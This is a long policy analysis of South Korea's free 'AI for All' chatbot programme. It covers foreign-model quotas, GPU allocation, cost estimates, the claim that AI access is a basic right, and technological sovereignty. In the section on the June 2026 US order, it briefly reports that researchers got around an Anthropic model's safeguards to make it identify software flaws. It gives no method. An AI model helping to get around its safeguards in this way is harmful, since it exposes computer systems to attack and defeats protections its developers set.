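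They are also slightly unfair to foreign models, which tend to need more tokens for the same Korean text. Upstage measured them using 1.2 to 1.9 times as many tokens as Solar. If that range held against the other Korean models too, a foreign model that wrote 20 out of 100 equally long answers would account for 23% to 32% of the tokens. The operator would break the limit even though the foreign model wrote exactly a fifth of the text.

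In other cases, counting output tokens understates an operator's reliance on foreign models. A foreign model that extracts a name and a date from a photographed form performs a difficult task but produces very few tokens. An operator could also raise its domestic share by making its Korean models' answers longer than necessary. Output tokens are still a reasonable measure because they track the amount of computing more closely than request counts do, but the ministry would need to look at more than the total.

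During the selection, the evaluators examined how each bidder would sort its models into tiers and route requests among them, for instance by sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one. Once the services are running, the ministry plans to check the actual shares in the operators' logs.

### What "free and unlimited" covers

On the opening day, MLex's *South Korea unveils plan for free, unlimited homegrown AI chatbot service* (2026) reported the promise of free and unlimited use. This promise covers the essential functions of the chatbot and the public-service agent. Operators may charge fees, show advertising or earn money in some other way for specialised services and advanced features.

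The ministry says a general-purpose chatbot is for answering questions, searching for information and drafting documents, so an operator could not start charging after a set number of drafts a day. It could charge for an agent that plans someone's retirement. A slower mode that reasons at length before it answers is harder to classify, because it is both part of the chatbot and an advanced feature. 이 reports that Lee Jong-geun left decisions about paid versions of advanced features to the companies.

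Foreign companies usually make money from free chatbots by letting people use them up to a limit and then inviting them to subscribe. An AI for All operator cannot limit use of the basic service, so it has to sell something better. The more useful the free version is, the less there is left to sell, which gives the operator a reason to label its best new functions "advanced". The rule on what must be free is much looser than the rule on usage limits, which is clear and easy to check. An operator could follow both rules while giving citizens unlimited use of a rather plain chatbot.

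The rules on advertising are less clear. 안 mentions it only for specialised and advanced features, which suggests that the basic chatbot should carry none. Operators may use people's data to improve their services if they get consent or remove identifying details first, and they are responsible for keeping the data safe.

From 2027 the ministry wants to add agents for managing savings, planning retirement and finding housing. If these count as specialised agents, much of what the programme adds after its first year might not be free.

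### How the ministry chose the winners

The selection had two rounds. In the written round, evaluators judged the quality of the models and the service, and the bidders' plans for using the GPUs and running the infrastructure. In the second round, each bidder gave a presentation with a video of a prototype. Evaluators considered how convenient the service would be, how the bidder would attract users and ensure quality and safety, and what it would contribute to the Korean AI industry, according to 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시 [상보]*. A budget review came before the contracts.

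The tender offers Nvidia GPUs, but Kim Myeong-seon of NIPA told the briefing that a consortium with a Korean AI chip maker could expect extra credit for contribution to the industry, since most of those makers are start-ups.

안's report lists the criteria without the points for each, so readers can't tell whether a strong plan for attracting users could make up for a weak one on safety. The ministry also withheld the scores and the ranking, saying the bidders had asked it to. The day before, it had published the scores from the second round of the foundation model contest. Secrecy is harder to defend for AI for All than for that contest, because the winners will serve the whole population and may handle applications for welfare benefits. But the top-ranked bidder will soon be known, because it gets twice as many GPUs as the other winners.

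### The GPUs and the operators' own money

The government set aside 512 B200 GPUs for 2026. Two winners would have received 256 each. With three winners, the first gets 256 and the other two get 128 each, so adding a third operator halves the second bidder's allocation without reducing the top bidder's. The ministry could adjust these numbers to the bidders' needs and results.

The ministry values a B200 at 6.6 million won a month, or about $4,600. The whole allocation is worth about 13.5 billion won ($9 million) over the four months of the first contract. The first-placed operator's share is worth 6.8 billion won, and the other two operators' shares are worth 3.4 billion won each. Each remaining team in the foundation model contest is due to get about twice as many B200s as the three AI for All operators combined.

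Lee Jong-geun defended the difference by saying that the operators are not training models. The 2026 GPUs are for building and launching the services, and he said the number for running them in 2027 could be different. One company head at the briefing doubted that 512 GPUs could cope with the first weeks of public use. NIPA plans to let operators use idle GPUs, for example at night, to improve their services, but officials had not yet decided exactly what else to allow.

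The value in won also matters because operators have to match the government's support with their own money. Neither 안 nor 이 gives the matching rate. If operators had to put in one won for every won of support, the first-placed operator would owe 6.8 billion won for 2026. SK Telecom, KT or Kakao could easily afford that, but a start-up leading its own bid would have found it much harder. Matching support on the scale of the 2027 budget at the same rate would be a serious expense even for a large company.

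### Judging the services by their users

The ministry chose the number of users as its main measure of success, ahead of benchmark scores. Lee Jong-geun argued that users' experience matters more than technical results, and that people will not use a service that performs badly. He said the ministry was also persuaded by the industry's view that it becomes clear within about a week of launch whether a service has caught on.

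There is a good case for this, because a model can lead on a benchmark without people liking it, as Motif's elimination from the foundation model contest showed. A free service that nobody uses would also waste public money, however well its model does in tests.

But the reports from the briefing do not define a user, and a count of daily users would be much lower than a monthly one. Different sources could also give different counts, as they have for ChatGPT. The operators' own logs would be more accurate, but the companies would then be supplying the figures used to decide their future support.

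A raw user total is also a poor measure of whether the programme is reaching the right people. It counts a first-time AI user the same as an office worker who already uses ChatGPT, though the office worker is far easier to attract. An operator with a popular app can gain millions of users by adding a chatbot button to it. The measure works worst for the public-service agent. Someone who uses the agent once a year to claim a benefit worth a million won may gain more than someone who chats every day, but will hardly show up in the statistics. The number of completed applications would be a better measure for the agent.

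The emphasis on users can also conflict with the quota. If people find the Korean models weaker than the foreign ones they already use for free, the quickest way for an operator to keep those users would be to send more requests to a foreign model. It would then have to pay for those requests itself and risk breaking the 20% limit. The ministry may want this, since it pressures operators to find or build better Korean models, but the rules could also cause a service to lose users.

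An operator with very few users might lose its place. Lee Jong-geun said it would be wrong to keep supporting a poor service just because it had been selected, and that the ministry should consider choosing a new company after a yearly review. He presented this only as an idea and gave no minimum number of users. Replacing an operator would be awkward because its users would have to move to another service, and the new company would have at most a few years of support, until the end of 2030, to build an audience.

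## The claim that access to AI is a basic right

On 21 July 2026, the day of the tender briefing, President Lee's chief of staff for policy, Kim Yong-beom, published a Facebook post titled "In the AI era, the state organizes the market". Kim wrote, "Access to AI should now be regarded as a basic right," as translated in *AI access is now basic right, presidential policy aide says* (Bahk, 2026). An editorial in the Electronic Times quotes the original sentence, "AI에 대한 접근은 이제 하나의 기본권으로 보아야 한다".

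The Korean verb, 보아야 한다, means "ought to be seen as", so Kim was arguing that people should recognise a right. The headline of Bahk's report turned this into a statement of fact.

At a cabinet meeting that year, Lee suggested a narrower entitlement, with a minimum level of AI guaranteed to everyone and a charge for better features, according to Kim Won-bae, an editorial writer at the JoongAng Ilbo newspaper. Science minister Bae had told the meeting that the service would be free through 2028 and that companies would then take over. Lee worried that people who had become used to a free service would leave once they had to pay. Kim thought Bae was treating the service as industrial policy, while Lee was treating it as a social right. But Bae also talks about inclusion, and on 4 September he told the three operators that AI for All should be the start of an "AI basic society" in which everyone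 uses AI, as 안 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "외산 AI와 차별화 못하면 '모두의 AI' 실패" [현장]*.

### A right without a court

Korean lawyers use the term "basic right" (기본권) for the fundamental rights in the Constitution, such as the right to education. Someone who believes the state has violated one of these rights can take the case to the Constitutional Court. An aide's Facebook post cannot add to those rights, so Kim's claim is a policy aim, like the "AI basic society" in the government's AI action plan.

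A bill in the National Assembly would go further by giving every citizen a right of access to "AI basic services", a right to an explanation when an AI system makes a decision about them, and a right to have that decision reviewed. Twelve lawmakers, including Cha Ji-ho of the ruling Democratic Party, filed it on 2 September, according to 김 of ZDNet Korea. A new subcommittee would investigate violations and could order those responsible to correct them. The existing AI Basic Act mostly deals with industry, technology and safety, and presumably does not already give citizens these rights.

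Even this bill might not guarantee anyone a chatbot. It covers AI in fields such as medicine, education, finance, labour and welfare, and committees for each field would help set the standard for basic services. The value of the right of access would depend on those standards. The rights to an explanation and a review are more definite, and would matter more to someone whose welfare application an AI system had got wrong.

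South Korea has used the language of rights for digital policy before. In 2023 the previous government issued a Digital Bill of Rights, which its official guide describes as a basic direction for a new digital order. The guide left specific legal changes to later research and public discussion, led by the responsible ministries.

For now, the strongest protection is in the programme's rules. Operators must keep the essential functions free even after they have used up the computing power that the government pays for, Bahk reports. Kong Jin-ho of the ministry said this principle would still apply as the services became more sophisticated. Citizens are not parties to the operators' contracts, so it would be up to the government to enforce the rule or relax it, and on 1 December the president asked for it to be relaxed.

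### Kim's argument

According to Seoul Shinmun's summary of his post, Kim argues that AI increasingly determines people's chances in education and work, so differences in the ability to use it can become differences in income and opportunity. He believes companies will not close the gap by themselves, so the state has to make sure that nobody is left out. In the fullest English account, Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026), Kim compares AI with primary education and public health, which the state provides because they are basic rights, whether or not they are profitable. He wants to guarantee everyone a minimum of computing power. He distinguishes this from cash welfare, which he says helps people consume, whereas computing helps them produce.

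There is good evidence that AI is useful at work in South Korea, but less evidence that people need it. About half of employees have used generative AI for their jobs. 장 also cites OECD figures in which 28% of South Korean firms with ten or more employees had adopted AI, which was the highest share in the OECD but still left most of them without it. By the estimates in the same paper, generative AI could assist 15.9% of the country's workers in their jobs and automate the work of another 9.8%. For the other three quarters, not using a chatbot is unlikely to be a serious handicap soon.

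The case is weaker still for public services, because citizens can already apply for benefits without AI. If agencies come to rely on AI agents and cut back their counters and telephone lines, people will need AI to deal with the state. The argument for a right will then be much stronger, although the government will have created the need itself.

### Who is left out, and why

According to Kim and Han, the government is thinking mainly of the roughly 21 million users who pay nothing and so have a limited supply of tokens. But some people who don't pay could afford a subscription. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a week has no reason to subscribe, whatever their income.

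Price also cannot explain why 23% of Korean internet users have never used AI, since they could have tried ChatGPT or Gemini for free. Some may not know how to start, and others may not trust the answers or see any use for them. Another free chatbot does little to address these problems unless it is easier to use or does something the existing ones do not.

The ministry's yearly survey of the digital divide, which compares disadvantaged groups with the general population on access to devices, skills and use, supports the same conclusion. In the editions before AI for All began, low-income households were close to the average, disabled people were further behind, and older people were furthest behind. The groups lagged much more in skills than in access. The survey covers computers and mobile devices in general, so it does not measure the AI gap directly, but this pattern is a poor fit for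 a policy that relies mainly on making AI free.

Kim said that guaranteeing computing power was less like giving people fish or teaching them to fish than like putting a fishing rod in everyone's hands. But many of the people he wants to reach already have access to AI and have never learned to use it. Bae's comparison with the alphabet and arithmetic fits the evidence better, since children learn both from teachers over several years.

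The best reply is that a good public-service agent reduces the skill people need, because it could find benefits they did not know to ask about. This argument is strong, but it depends on the agent working reliably for people who are unlikely to notice its mistakes.

### Which market is locked?

Kim describes the AI market as "locked" rather than empty. Hospitals wait for looser regulations, regulators wait for successful examples, and companies wait for clear demand. Each has a sensible reason to wait, but as a result none of them acts. The state can break the deadlock by taking the first risk in its own services, where it can build examples, data and public trust.

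Kim's account of the market is plausible for hospitals, classrooms and government offices, but it does not describe consumer chatbots, which he treats as a small market that has already opened. Tens of millions of Koreans use them, and several large companies compete to offer them for free. His argument therefore supports the public-service agent and the opening of government data much better than it supports a free general-purpose chatbot.

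The chatbot has a separate purpose in the post, which is to bring users to Korean platforms by offering free Korean AI, "allowing demand and data to accumulate", as The Express Tribune's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026) quotes Kim. This may well be good industrial policy, but it benefits the companies first, which makes it an odd reason to give for a citizen's right.

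The promise that the state will withdraw is also hard to reconcile with a right, since governments do not plan to withdraw from primary education. Kim warned that a state that organises a market can easily end up clinging to particular companies, and said it should step aside once the market works. He also wrote that the state should not start unless it can see how the market would later stand without support, according to NewsTomato.

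Kim also argued that even if the market never does, the spending is justified if narrowing the gap is worth more than it costs. This is a more modest claim than the one about rights, and probably a better one, because a right holds even when it is expensive to honour, whereas Kim's argument holds only if the benefits exceed the cost. To test that, the government would need to know how many people began using AI because of the programme and what they gained.

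### What a free Korean chatbot adds

Free foreign chatbots already exist, so the programme has to offer more than another one. Bae said at the cabinet meeting on 1 December that matching the free versions would have no merit and that the advantage lay in giving people something close to a paid service for free. He also said that AI for All had reached 90% of the performance of foreign paid versions, according to *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'* (송, 2026).

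Song's report does not name the test behind the 90%. In August, the three models still in the foundation model contest scored 51% to 62% as high as the best foreign model on the Artificial Analysis index. A model with half the score is not necessarily half as useful, the models may have improved since, and operators can use foreign models for up to a fifth of the service. Still, 90% is a large claim to accept without knowing what was compared.

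If it is true, the people who gain most will be those who already have access to AI but keep reaching the limits of free plans or now pay for a subscription. Bae has said he wants to attract paying subscribers. In July he told reporters that the services had to be even better to persuade people to leave foreign products "they already pay for".

Today's free plans may also not last. Kim and Han write that the government wants to secure people's access in case foreign companies raise prices or restrict use. This is a reasonable precaution, since citizens have no right to a free plan that a company chooses to offer. But it only justifies a guarantee that begins when the foreign services become worse or more expensive, and a fund for subscriptions could provide that too.

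A right to AI does not imply a right to Korean AI, just as a right to medicine does not imply a right to Korean medicine. Kim Won-bae suggests that the state help citizens use tools already on the market and concentrate its support on vulnerable groups. Kim Yong-beom wrote in his post, as 최 reports, that a country that relies on others for the whole basis of its AI is helpless if they cut off supply, raise prices or change their policies. This could serve as a reply, but it is an argument about national security and could be right even if citizens had no right to AI. If they did have one, American models could satisfy it for as long as they remained available.

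### Does a right have to be free?

최 reports that Lee called on 1 December for a charge that burdens nobody. Such a charge is compatible with a right of access, because a right to something necessary requires a price that everyone can pay. Coupons could meet that requirement if they covered the full cost for people with little money. 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) reports that the government is still presenting the service as free while it considers vouchers.

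Lee's other proposal that day, a "data dividend", is harder to reconcile with Kim's argument. Lee reasoned that AI for All becomes smarter the more people use it, so users should receive benefits in return, with more going to heavier users. The largest benefits would then go to people already comfortable with AI, and an 80-year-old who asks the agent about a pension once a year would get almost nothing. Paying people for valuable data may be fair, but it is a trade, and the state would need a different policy to guarantee a minimum for everyone.

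South Koreans have a more definite entitlement to broadband, which has been a universal service under the Telecommunications Business Act since 2020. The government requires KT, now one of the AI for All operators, to connect homes that no provider serves, and other telecoms companies share the losses. Households still pay a monthly bill, with discounts for disabled and low-income customers. The rules also set a minimum speed, which an inspector can measure. AI for All names three companies and lists the functions that must be free, but nobody has an equally simple measure of whether a chatbot's answers are good enough.

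### Seoul's alternative

The city of Seoul offers a small example of the policy that Kim Won-bae prefers. In June 2026 it announced Seoul Learn AI, which gives 1,000 members of its Seoul Learn education programme free access to nine paid models (Lee, 2026, *Seoul Learn offers students free access to ChatGPT, other premium AI tools*). The models include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and Upstage is the only Korean developer. High-school students and older learners can apply. Each participant gets up to 10,000 credits a month, worth about 21,000 won ($14), for up to nine months.

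The city requires applicants to complete training in AI ethics, which covers checking facts and protecting personal information, and to take a test of their AI skills before they get a place. Participants take another test every three months. This should give the city some evidence of whether they learn anything, but without a comparison group it will be hard to say how much of any improvement came from the scheme.

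The credits for all 1,000 learners have a total face value of at most 189 million won (about $130,000) over nine months. At the same rate, the 250 billion won allocated to AI for All for 2027 would pay for a year of credits for just under one million people. That is about 2% of the population and far fewer than the number who have never used AI. Providing credits would be a generous programme for a well-chosen group but a poor way to reach everyone, even before adding the cost of teachers.

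Seoul's selection method also shows why a scheme like this is not a right. The city gives the 1,000 places to the first applicants who finish the training and the test. Later applicants get nothing, however poor they are, and people who do not know how to start with AI are likely to finish later than enthusiasts. A national version would have to choose people by need.

### Who counts as "every citizen"

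Officials promise the service to 국민 누구나 ("any citizen"), so it is unclear whether foreign residents would qualify. The word 국민 normally means nationals, though politicians also use it loosely for the public. An operator could easily let foreign residents use the chatbot. Giving them access to the public-service agent would be harder, because it has to verify identities and many benefits depend on nationality or residence status. Kim's reasoning applies to foreigners too, since AI affects a migrant worker's opportunities in the same way, but he refers only to citizens.

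The promise also doesn't settle how children would use the services. When a company relies on consent to process personal data, South Korean privacy law requires a parent's consent for a child under 14, so younger children could not simply sign up alone. An operator might also reasonably give them a more restricted chatbot than adults get.

The tender allows a service to be just an app or a website, which is little use to people without a smartphone or computer. SK Telecom plans to offer access by telephone and KT through the television, which could help, especially older people. The tender does not appear to require either, so people without a smartphone may depend on what one or two operators choose to offer.

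## The aim of depending less on foreign AI

The other official reason for AI for All is technological sovereignty, a country's ability to keep using and controlling a technology without depending on foreign suppliers. Science minister Bae made the case at a press conference on 20 July 2026, the day before the tender briefing. He asked whether Koreans could keep using their AI services if these suddenly stopped or cost 20 or 100 times as much, according to *배경훈 부총리 "독자 AI 확보 못하면 글로벌 기업에 종속...피지컬AI 3년 내 성과"* (서, 2026). He expected governments to control the most capable models almost like nuclear weapons. Bae said many citizens use American services, while Korean industry uses Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

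최 reports that Kim Yong-beom made much the same argument in his Facebook post the next day, adding that the United States and China already treat their own AI as a security matter. On 16 July the ministry had told the president that American controls on access made independent Korean models more important. The ministry aimed to have a model ranked around the world's top ten by the end of the year, according to 정 (2026), *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다*.

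### Four aims under one word

"Sovereignty" covers at least four aims here: keeping AI available, controlling data, having AI that suits the Korean language and Korean institutions, and creating demand for Korean developers. The tender's rules support some of these aims more than others.

The 80% minimum for domestic models means that most of the service would still have a model to run on if a foreign supplier withdrew. The reports from the briefing mention no requirement for operators to show that Korean models could take over the foreign share at short notice, although this would be a cheap and useful test.

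The quota does less to protect data. An operator that runs a model on its own machines in Korea can keep conversations in the country, whoever trained the model. A downloaded Chinese model on a server in Seoul could do this as well as a Korean one, but it would count as foreign. The tender deals with data mainly through rules on consent and on removing identifying details. In February 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its chatbot app in South Korea at the request of the privacy regulator, which later found that the company had sent users' prompts to another Chinese firm without their consent.

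A domestic model is also not necessarily much better at Korean than a foreign one. SK Telecom's A.X K2 only narrowly beat a Chinese model on Korean language and culture. For a citizen applying for a benefit, links to Government24 and other state systems matter more than the model's nationality, and a foreign model could use the same links if the government allowed it.

Operators must use other Korean companies' models for 30% of the service, a rule meant to create demand for those models. The Next Web says the programme guarantees domestic developers a market. The ministry was open about this aim, so the article is unfair to call the programme "a sovereign AI play disguised as a public service". According to Kim and Han, the government also expects Korean models to improve as more citizens use them.

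### The June 2026 shutdown

Five weeks before Bae's press conference, the United States cut off access to two American models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was only for a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems.

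Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The US government did not publish the order or its reasons. The most likely legal basis is a 2018 export control law, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. That law lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had used this power fairly regularly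 for chip exports to China, but never this broadly.

Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same flaws. Nam (2026), in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, cites the news site Semafor, which gave another reason for the order, concern that a group linked to China had gained access.

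The Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics lost the access to Mythos they had received earlier that month. 심 (2026) wrote in *"AI 영토 뺏기면 기술 식민지"…'소버린 AI'에 사활 거는 이유* that Korea's status as an ally had earned it no exception. This is true, but American customers lost both models too. However, the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June. Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners on 30 June, the day the controls ended. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days.

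The US government also asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Companies sometimes impose limits themselves. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped serving companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, even those operating in other countries.

### How far these cases support the fear

The June order shows that even a US ally can lose access to foreign AI within hours, without a published reason. It is much weaker evidence for a free national chatbot. The order applied to two models that had been out for three days. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the order did not affect ChatGPT or Gemini, the services most Koreans use. Three days after the order, the business daily 이데일리 (Edaily) reported that it had alarmed Korean companies that relied on foreign models but had not caused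 service outages in Korea.

AI for All would also have been little help to the three organisations that lost access to Mythos, because they needed an expert tool for finding security flaws. Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, told Nam that replacing the leading models through the national foundation model project would be extremely difficult. The government's separate push for a Korean cybersecurity model is a more direct response. According to Park's *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (2026), fears about access to foreign models sped up that push.

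In both American cases, the government restricted the newest and most capable models. If it keeps doing this, Koreans may get the best models late but will keep access to the ordinary ones. *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (Nam, 2026) reports that Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chairman of the National AI Strategy Committee, warned on 31 August that controls on top models could return at any time.

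A ban on all American chatbots would do far more damage and, judging by the June order, could take effect just as quickly. It is also much less likely, because American companies would lose millions of Korean users. AI for All makes most sense as insurance against this unlikely event, so its value depends on how well it would work during a ban.

The evidence for sudden price rises is thinner. When Fable 5 returned, many subscribers' plans covered it for only a week, and only up to half of their weekly limit. After that, they had to pay for it with credits. So a company can make its best model more expensive at short notice. But if an ordinary chatbot became 20 times as expensive, most users would switch to a competitor. Bae himself praised Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI that reportedly competes with the best American models at relatively low cost. A Korean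 company that has downloaded such a model can keep running it even if American companies raise their prices, though it can't be sure of getting the next version.

### Korean models on American chips

The government supplies the operators with Nvidia chips, so even a Korean model depends on foreign hardware. Ministry official Kim Kyung-man said in a question-and-answer session reported by 안 that about 170 billion of the 250 billion won allocated for 2027 is for GPU use. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the South Korean government and companies, so this dependence is growing.

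Losing a chip supplier would be less sudden than losing a model. Anthropic could switch off Mythos 5 in Korea the same day because the model ran on computers it controlled. GPUs already installed in Korean data centres would keep working if exports stopped. Operators could not easily expand, and their chips would gradually become outdated, but the operators would probably have several years to find another supplier.

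The United States depends on South Korea too. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, without which Nvidia could not build a B200. Lim argues that Korea should use its strength in chip manufacturing to become a trusted partner and secure its access to advanced AI. This might protect the country better than any quota, but Korea's strength in chips did not help in June, when the order made no exception for the countries that supply the memory. The US lifted the order after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards.

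### Rebellions and FuriosaAI

Two Korean start-ups, Rebellions and FuriosaAI, design neural processing units (NPUs), which are chips built for AI calculations. Their main products run finished models, which is most of what AI for All needs chips for. In July 2025 LG AI Research reported that FuriosaAI's RNGD chip ran one of LG's EXAONE models with 2.25 times the performance per watt of the GPUs it was compared with. That model had 32 billion parameters, while LG's latest has 750 billion.

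Large models need so much memory that they are harder to run on these chips. Stored at one byte per parameter, a common format, A.X K2 takes up 688 gigabytes before it has processed any text.

| Chip | Memory per chip (gigabytes) | Chips needed to hold A.X K2 |
|---|---|---|
| FuriosaAI RNGD | 48 | 15 |
| Rebellions Rebel-Quad | 144 | 5 |
| Nvidia B200 | about 180 | 4 |

The chips also have to exchange data constantly while the model generates an answer, so slow connections between them can cancel out the benefit of fast chips. Nvidia is strong in these connections as well. On 9 November 2026 Edaily reported that Rebellions was joining Nvidia's chip ecosystem and would use Nvidia's high-speed connection technology to sell to data centres worldwide. This is probably good for Rebellions' business, but it would make a Korean alternative to Nvidia partly dependent on the American company.

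Another weak point for FuriosaAI is that TSMC makes its RNGD chip in Taiwan, while Samsung makes Rebellions' Rebel-Quad. SK Telecom and KT both have stakes in Rebellions, which gives two of the three operators a reason to try its chips. The tender encourages this but does not require it. Bae's larger plan is to offer other countries a "full stack" of Korean models, services and NPUs. Korean chips could take over some of the work in AI for All, especially with smaller models, but the 2027 budget is still based on Nvidia GPUs.

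### If the foreign chatbots are better

On 4 September, at the programme's kick-off event, Kakao vice president Kim Se-woong conceded that American AI tools may be hard to beat on performance alone for now. He said Kakao would concentrate on convenience this year and next. Lee Jin-hyung of KT thought general search and conversation would not be enough to attract users. Both were being realistic, given how far the Korean models trailed in August's tests.

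The quota leaves people free to keep using ChatGPT, so they may try the Korean service once and go back if it is weaker. South Korea would then depend on foreign AI as much as before, while also paying for a domestic service. A little-used Korean chatbot would still have some value in an emergency, but its operator would suddenly need computing power for millions of new users, at a time when high demand made GPUs hard to find.

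Operators may use foreign models for up to a fifth of the service, and only for its most demanding functions. This improves the service but leaves those functions vulnerable if access to the models is cut off. Operators could prepare a Korean model as a substitute, so that users would get worse answers instead of none. Fable 5 has a similar fallback. When its safeguards block a request, the system passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, and notifies the user.

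In the long term, Bae wants to close the gap by trying to build a model as good as the world's best, alongside the national foundation model project. In July the government had not decided how much to invest or how to proceed. Ha is less sure about the existing contest and wants a review of whether it still serves its original purpose and can narrow the gap with the leading models.

### Korean companies that charge

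A free service with public support can also take customers from Korean companies. Samjeomsam, a tax app from a Korean start-up, charges a fee to claim income tax refunds. In March 2025 the National Tax Service launched a free refund service, which helped taxpayers but hurt the app. AI for All could similarly hurt companies that charge for finding benefits or filling in forms. Start-ups that sell a general-purpose chatbot have less to lose, because they already compete with free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini.

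Start-ups that take part in the programme could benefit from it. The 2027 budget includes 50 billion won for expanding the range of AI agents, and each consortium is due to receive another 10 billion won, partly for work with the companies taking part. A small developer could sell a specialised agent to far more customers through Kakao or SK Telecom than on its own.

An outside developer would need one of three large companies to allow it onto its platform, and that company could later build a competing agent. Kim Kyung-man said that the 50 billion won might go directly to the three consortia's platforms. If it does, the programme will create demand mainly for companies that are already large. Reserving some of the money for outside developers would be better.

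### Foreign AI companies in Korea

The government limits foreign models in AI for All while seeking investment from the companies that make them. On 1 October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met President Lee and the leaders of Samsung and SK. Samsung and SK joined Stargate, OpenAI's project to build AI data centres, and planned to raise memory chip production to 900,000 wafers a month. The ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI on building data centres outside the Seoul area (OpenAI, *AI in South Korea*, 2025).

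In the same document, OpenAI recommends a "dual-track strategy". South Korea would develop its own AI for national security and work with foreign companies in fields such as health care, education and support for small businesses. The document warns against pursuing sovereignty at the expense of the country's critical industries. OpenAI would profit from this advice, but a manufacturer that had to use a weaker model could indeed fall behind its foreign competitors. AI for All avoids that problem because its quota applies only to the operators' services, and other companies can buy any AI.

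OpenAI's argument is less convincing on security. The company presents partnerships as a way to stay close to the best technology while managing the risks of dependence. But the Korean organisations with access to Mythos lost it in June 2026 even though they were in Anthropic's own partner programme. A data centre in Korea would not have preserved their access, because the order depended on the user's nationality.

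The quota could also cause trade friction. In a joint fact sheet in November 2025, South Korea and the United States agreed that American companies should not face discrimination in laws and policies on digital services. An American developer could argue that a 20% limit on foreign models breaks that promise. The ministry could reply that the limit applies only to companies that chose to join a subsidised programme, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude remain available to every Korean.

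The operators themselves work with American AI companies. SK Telecom invested $100 million in Anthropic in 2023, KT signed a five-year partnership with Microsoft in 2024, and Kakao added ChatGPT to its messaging app in October 2025. Kakao therefore has to persuade people to use a mostly Korean chatbot when the same app already offers ChatGPT, the market leader.

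## What free and unlimited use would cost

Every user who switches from ChatGPT to an AI for All operator adds to that operator's costs, because it must answer all of the user's basic questions without setting a limit. On 17 July 2026, four days after the tender opened, Nam estimated that the government's GPUs would let each operator serve about 18.4 million people a day, compared with about 23 million generative AI users in South Korea. A figure that a ministry official gave in September implies only about a fourteenth as many users per GPU.

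### From one GPU to 18.4 million people

Nam started from the Nvidia benchmark of about 10,000 tokens a second for one B200, which was measured Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from the American company Meta. If each person receives 50 tokens a second, which is faster than anyone reads, one GPU can answer 200 people at once. Nam assumed two operators with 256 GPUs each, so each operator could answer about 51,000 people at once.

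Many more people than that can use the service over a day, since each needs it only briefly. Nam's typical user asks four questions a day and gets answers of 500 tokens each, which takes 40 seconds in total. If people spread their questions evenly over 24 hours, 256 GPUs could serve about 110 million people. Real users tend to come at the same times, so Nam assumed that peak demand is six times the daily average. That reduces the number of people the GPUs could serve to a sixth, or about 18.4 million.

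This result depends on how many tokens the GPUs generate and how many each user needs, not on the speed of 50 tokens a second. If answers arrived twice as fast, a GPU could serve only half as many people at once, but each person would finish in half the time. The GPUs' output and users' needs could both easily be far from Nam's figures. Nam warned that the estimate holds only for light, well-optimised models, short and simple questions, and no sudden rush of users. Nvidia's benchmark presumably also shows its chip at its best.

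### How many GPUs the operators received

Reports of the actual allocation disagree. 박 (2026), in *SKT·카카오·KT, '모두의 AI' 개발 시동…1000만 MAU 목표*, wrote that the ministry would give 512 B200s to each of the three consortia but also that the amounts would differ, which is contradictory. 안, reporting the ministry's announcement of the winners, gives 512 as the total, with 256 for the first-placed operator and 128 for each of the others, which matches the formula in the tender. Telecompaper's *SKT, KT, Kakao consortia selected for national 'AI for All' project*, which cites the Yonhap news agency, also gives 512 as the total.

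At least two of the three operators therefore have half as many GPUs as Nam assumed, which reduces their capacity to 9.2 million daily users. According to 안, ministry official Kim Kyung-man declined to publish the ranking on 4 September but said the three scores were almost the same. A small difference in scores thus gave one operator twice as many GPUs as its competitors. 박 adds that some consortia will also use their own GPUs, so the government's share is a minimum.

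### When each user needs more tokens

An agent that applies for a childcare allowance generates text at every step, from finding the form to checking for mistakes, and the parent never sees most of it. If such tasks raised average use to 20,000 tokens a day, ten times Nam's assumption, an operator with 256 GPUs could serve only 1.8 million daily users. The factor of ten is an illustration, and actual use could vary widely with the complexity of the request.

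Most of this extra demand should come after the launch. The operators plan to focus on chatbots this year and connect specialised agents from 2027, according to *전화·포털·카톡 ‘AI비서’ 3사 승부… 개인정보·안전성 관건* (최 and 윤, 2026).

Chatbots can become expensive too. Nam's calculation counts only the text a model writes, but the model also has to process the user's messages and the earlier conversation, so long conversations cost more. Nam thinks this matters especially because the programme is for people who are not used to AI and may need several attempts to get what they want.

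Nam also worries that free, unlimited access will attract people who now pay for heavy use. Someone who kept the service writing around the clock would occupy one of the 51,000 places in Nam's estimate. Each place can serve about 360 ordinary users at the busiest time, so if one user in 360 did this, nobody else could get an answer. Few people would do it by hand, but a program that sends questions automatically could do it easily.

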